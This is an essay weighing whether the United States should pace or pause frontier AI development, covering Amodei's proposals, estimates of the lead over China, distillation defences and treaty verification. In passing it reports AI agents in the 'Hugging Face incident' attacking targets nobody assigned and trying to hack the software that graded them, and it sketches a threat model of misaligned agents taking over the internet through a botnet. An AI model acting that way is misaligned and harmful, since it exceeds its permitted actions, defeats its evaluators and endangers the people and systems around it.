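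The most important assumption may be that slowing down reduces the chance of winning by 30 percentage points. If the reduction were only 10 points, slowing would be worth 0.595 + 0.255*v*, and it would beat racing unless *v* was below about −0.3, even at the original 30% risk. People who think a CCP victory would be terrible, but better than extinction, would then have to favour slowing down. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the American lead is and how much of it a slowdown would use up.

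### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to slow down. He had thought this made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about misalignment from them. He changed his mind because AI had, since about the summer, been doing more of the work of building its successors, and because of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

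Amodei proposes pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances without stopping it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines the term more exactly, as controlling when companies in one country, or anywhere, develop AI above a specified level. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. Leicht and Singer (2026) point to a different problem in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with the present speed.

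The plan has three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei writes that the second step, pacing within democracies, "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have, because CCP-associated projects would pull ahead if the slowdown lasted any longer. This is a conditional version of premise C3 of the futility argument, in which slowing down becomes useless only once the lead is used up. Amodei wants to enlarge that lead with tighter chip controls and measures against distillation.

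On 30 November he turned the plan into an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and it would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes that limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its own next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

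A laboratory with a seven-month lead can wait two or three months once and stay ahead, but repeated waits may use up the lead. Suppose the laboratory would otherwise produce a new generation of models every six months, and each wait delays the next generation by its full length. A rival that keeps its pace then gains two or three months per generation and closes the seven-month gap in about two years. The laboratory would lose less of its lead if its researchers could do other useful work during the wait, or if the rival had been relying on American models and slowed down too.

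### A gift to Beijing, a cartel or a suicide race

President Trump replied to Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Taken literally, these remarks imply that *v* is close to zero. If *v* is zero, racing is the better choice under the invented numbers unless it is much more dangerous than slowing down.

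Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage". He thinks a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Chinese companies already lead in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Compulsory tests could well make American companies more reluctant to publish such models, since they can't recall a model once they release it. But China took this lead while American companies were going as fast as they could, so the lead is weak evidence against slowing down. Widespread use of Qwen also doesn't give the CCP control over the people who downloaded it.

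Others suspect a scheme against smaller American companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established firms could afford to comply with the new rules. That may be true, and it is a reason to write the rules carefully, but it doesn't show whether America would lose its lead to China.

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that Amodei's earlier "entente" strategy is a suicide race. He thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner would lose control of what it had built. He wants each country to hold its companies to safety standards in its own interest and to concentrate on AI tools that people can control. If racing carried a 95% risk of extinction, slowing down would be better in the calculation above unless *v* was below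 about −0.93. Someone with Tegmark's view of the risk can therefore think as badly of the CCP as Amodei does and still refuse to race.

Amodei answers that companies can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz replies, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out in time that he was wrong. Mowshowitz is less worried about China than Amodei is, because he thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to restrain Chinese developers. He also supports the three chip bills that Amodei backs.

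### How long the lead is

In December 2026 an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese laboratories were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The smaller figure comes mostly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which found that comparable models were released about seven months apart on average. Release dates probably understate the gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The article's writer would add two months for this, making nine, but the headline estimate doesn't include that adjustment.

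For the larger figure, ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months, an estimate that draws on DeepSeek's published experiments with its R1 model.

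Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives a lead close to the one Epoch observed, which is encouraging, but evidence on distillation is scarce and other estimates vary considerably. According to ChinaTalk, 6.5 months is a little low because Chinese laboratories also learn from American ones in other ways. They can wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks for far less, read about techniques that have already worked, or steal secrets. The article calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

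IFP's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. If American laboratories used half as much computing power for development, their lead without drafting would fall from 13 months to a little under ten. ChinaTalk considers a similar slowdown, in which the government limits computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research, and concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it.

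The same rule of thumb supports an argument by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, that safety regulations would reduce America's lead very little. A regulation that took up 2% of a laboratory's computing power would set it back about three days. This is a good reply to the claim that compulsory testing would hand victory to China. The rule of thumb is less useful for judging a limit on automated research, because it comes from a period when people did most of the work. If Chinese laboratories let AI improve itself while American ones did not, the gap could close much faster than past trends suggest.

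In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies develop models at the same pace but wait longer to release them. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it at once, and a Chinese laboratory matches it in August. If the Americans wait until July to release the model, a Chinese laboratory that relied entirely on copying would match it the following February. Customers would still see a seven-month gap, but the real gap would be 13 months. A laboratory that relied on its own research would still take about seven months. Chinese laboratories do both, so the effect would be smaller than in the copying case. ChinaTalk expects that delays would at least preserve the real gap and might widen it. mtslive, in *America First*, similarly suggests that slower American releases would slow open models elsewhere, but calls this speculation.

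Delaying a release would not slow research inside an American company, though, and would do little to prevent accidents there. OpenAI had not yet released the model that attacked Hugging Face.

American companies are also trying to stop the copying directly. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. At OpenAI, testers who tried to recover hidden reasoning used to succeed 54% of the time and now succeed less than 1%. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect because the customer has to see the files a model edits and the commands it runs. MiniMax's campaign, which concentrated on coding, accounted for about 13 million of the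 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February 2026. A campaign by Alibaba, disclosed in September, involved 151 million exchanges. If the new defences work, the lead should grow towards 13 months, and delaying releases will add less to it because each release will give rivals less to copy.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States' lead in months matters less than its lead in computing power. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, he thinks the 3.5-fold advantage makes research only about 1.9 times faster. An American laboratory could therefore match its counterpart's pace with less than a third of its own computing power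 and use the rest for safety and security. If China put half its computing power into research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would still have 17 times as much computing power as China for running AI.

The estimates of the chip gap differ partly because they count different things. Parrack's figure of nine is for whole countries, and IFP's 16 is for top laboratories. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports a forecast that Huawei's chips will have only 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. All of these estimates show a large American advantage, which would shrink if export controls failed, or if Beijing pooled its companies' chips and Washington couldn't do the same. By Parrack's figures, four average Chinese laboratories together would have slightly more computing power than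 the leading American one.

Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow progress overall. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. That is plausible, though OpenAI is only one company and nobody knows how it would have done at a slower pace. His point about theft is stronger, because a laboratory that slows down has more time to secure its models against spies.

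### No lead feels long enough

On a trip to Washington, Qian kept hearing that America should get further ahead so that it could feel comfortable about pacing. She asked how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei doesn't give one either, since he wants the lead to be "as large as possible". A lead can always be larger, so this advice includes no point at which America may slow down.

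Her explanation is that people hardly look at the measured gap. They add other Chinese strengths to it, many of which do little for frontier AI:

- **Talent.** People cite researchers who have gone home from America. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States. Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and surplus power can't make up for missing chips.
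- **Data.** China has a huge population and extensive surveillance. But laboratories in both countries begin with much the same internet text, only about 1.1% of which is Chinese, and companies now spend far more of their computing power on later stages of training, which need specialised data.

Qian thinks none of these matters much during the months a slowdown would last. She concludes that the worry is more psychological than technical, and that unless someone addresses it, "get ahead first" will always be an argument against regulation. People can make that argument every year, whatever the size of the lead, because a short lead seems too risky to reduce and a longer one seems too valuable to give up.

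There are sensible reasons to want a longer lead. Situational Awareness warns that the greatest danger comes when two sides rush through an intelligence explosion neck and neck. Estimates of the lead are also uncertain, and a theft could erase it. But a government can put a number on the margin it needs. If it planned a four-month delay and thought its estimate of the lead could be wrong by three months, it would need a lead of about seven months, roughly what America has now. It could also say in advance that it would resume at full speed if the gap fell below a certain length. An official who thinks seven months is too short should then be able to say whether the delay or the margin is too small.

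### What an agreement would have to check

If both sides slowed down, neither would have to give up its lead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a joint slowdown cut the risk of extinction to 5% and left each side with an even chance of winning. Racing would then be better only if *v* was below about 0.25, instead of 0.47. Scott Alexander has asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Mowshowitz suspects Amodei would not. The question is useful to ask anyone who objects to a pause because of China, since anyone who answers no has other objections.

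Amodei's third step has four levels, which run from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei models it on the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which Washington and Moscow capped their long-range missiles. The column objects that satellites can count missiles but can't detect how fast AI is improving itself. From outside, a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering everyday questions. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty similarly exempted underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

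SALT also shows how countries can work around a cap. The first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, and both countries then put more warheads on each missile. Laboratories could similarly respond to a cap on chips by finding ways to do more with each chip.

Inspectors could detect more than satellites can. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described a method in which AI chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would compare snapshots from a random sample of chips with the record, then rerun short stretches of the training to confirm that the record was genuine. They would also need to know where the advanced chips were. The method suits large training runs best. It is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model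 practises tasks and learns from its successes, because much of the computing is spent running the model. Neither government would want the other's inspectors near its best models.

Amodei's embedded evaluators might eventually do some of this work, but Beijing would have little reason to trust people whom American companies choose and pay. The New Indian Express points out that bank examiners, whom Amodei takes as a precedent, work for the regulator. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* calls for the United Nations to begin a process on verification, and for a body with support beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems. More countries would accept such a body, but it could do little without the consent of the two with the leading laboratories.

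Amodei also makes the third step harder by asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Washington can do both by withholding chips while American laboratories slow down. But Chinese officials are unlikely to welcome an offer of cooperation from a government trying to make them fall further behind, and Bauschard asks how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A column in The New Indian Express describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader who pauses tempts the laggard to sprint. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. According to the column, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Chip controls could still be worth having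 because they make a sprint less likely to succeed, even if they don't make it less tempting.

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, observes that a slowdown would need both Trump and Xi, and that both rejected Amodei's proposal. Within weeks, however, they had agreed to smaller measures. After Xi's state visit in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. The American account called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

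If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese computers, an incident channel would let officials in Washington quickly tell Beijing that it was an accident, but the channel wouldn't slow either side down. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the test ban treaty that August. The hotline didn't produce the treaty, but the sequence shows that hostile governments can move quickly from talking about accidents to limiting weapons. It is uncertain whether this will happen with AI. The summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November gave Washington and Beijing an occasion to continue talking, but any follow-up is unclear.

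### Could enforcing a pause create a tyranny?

Some people oppose a global pause even if every government would sign it. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that enforcing one would require something close to a world government with sweeping powers. Matthew Barnett argued in *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause* (2023) that as chips and algorithms improve, more people can build dangerous AI with less equipment, so the authorities have to monitor more and more of what people do with computers. An agency strong enough to do that indefinitely could become the permanent global dictatorship that the pause was partly meant to prevent. Caplan's much higher estimate for a world with a single government supports this concern.

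The danger depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 410 in five years and two in ten. Inspectors could monitor data centres that hold 100,000 chips without intruding on anyone else, but they would have to search homes to find every pair of chips. A pause would probably also slow research on algorithms. If efficiency improved by only 50% a year, the same model would still take about 1,700 chips after ten years, which is a small data centre. Belrose and Barnett therefore have a much stronger case against an indefinite pause than against one of two or three years.

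Defenders of a pause can also point out that governments have restricted dangerous technology without creating a world state. Nearly every country has promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear sites without an army or the power to arrest anyone. The system has failed to stop a few countries, including North Korea. The world has survived those failures so far, but one secret superintelligence project might do far more harm. Fear of one would push governments towards stricter enforcement than they accept for nuclear material.

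Racing could also end in tyranny, the main fear behind the domination argument, so the chance of tyranny with a pause should be compared with the chance without one. If even a tenth of the futures in which a joint slowdown averts extinction end in a tyranny as bad as extinction, the value of *v* below which racing is better rises from 0.25 to 0.46, almost where it stood when one side slowed down alone. If racing created an equal danger of tyranny, much of that increase would disappear.

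A treaty could be designed to reduce the danger. The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres, so that no world police force would be necessary. The agreement could also lapse after three years unless both governments renewed it. An expiry date would make it harder for an emergency power to become permanent, but each side would also know when to have its next model ready.
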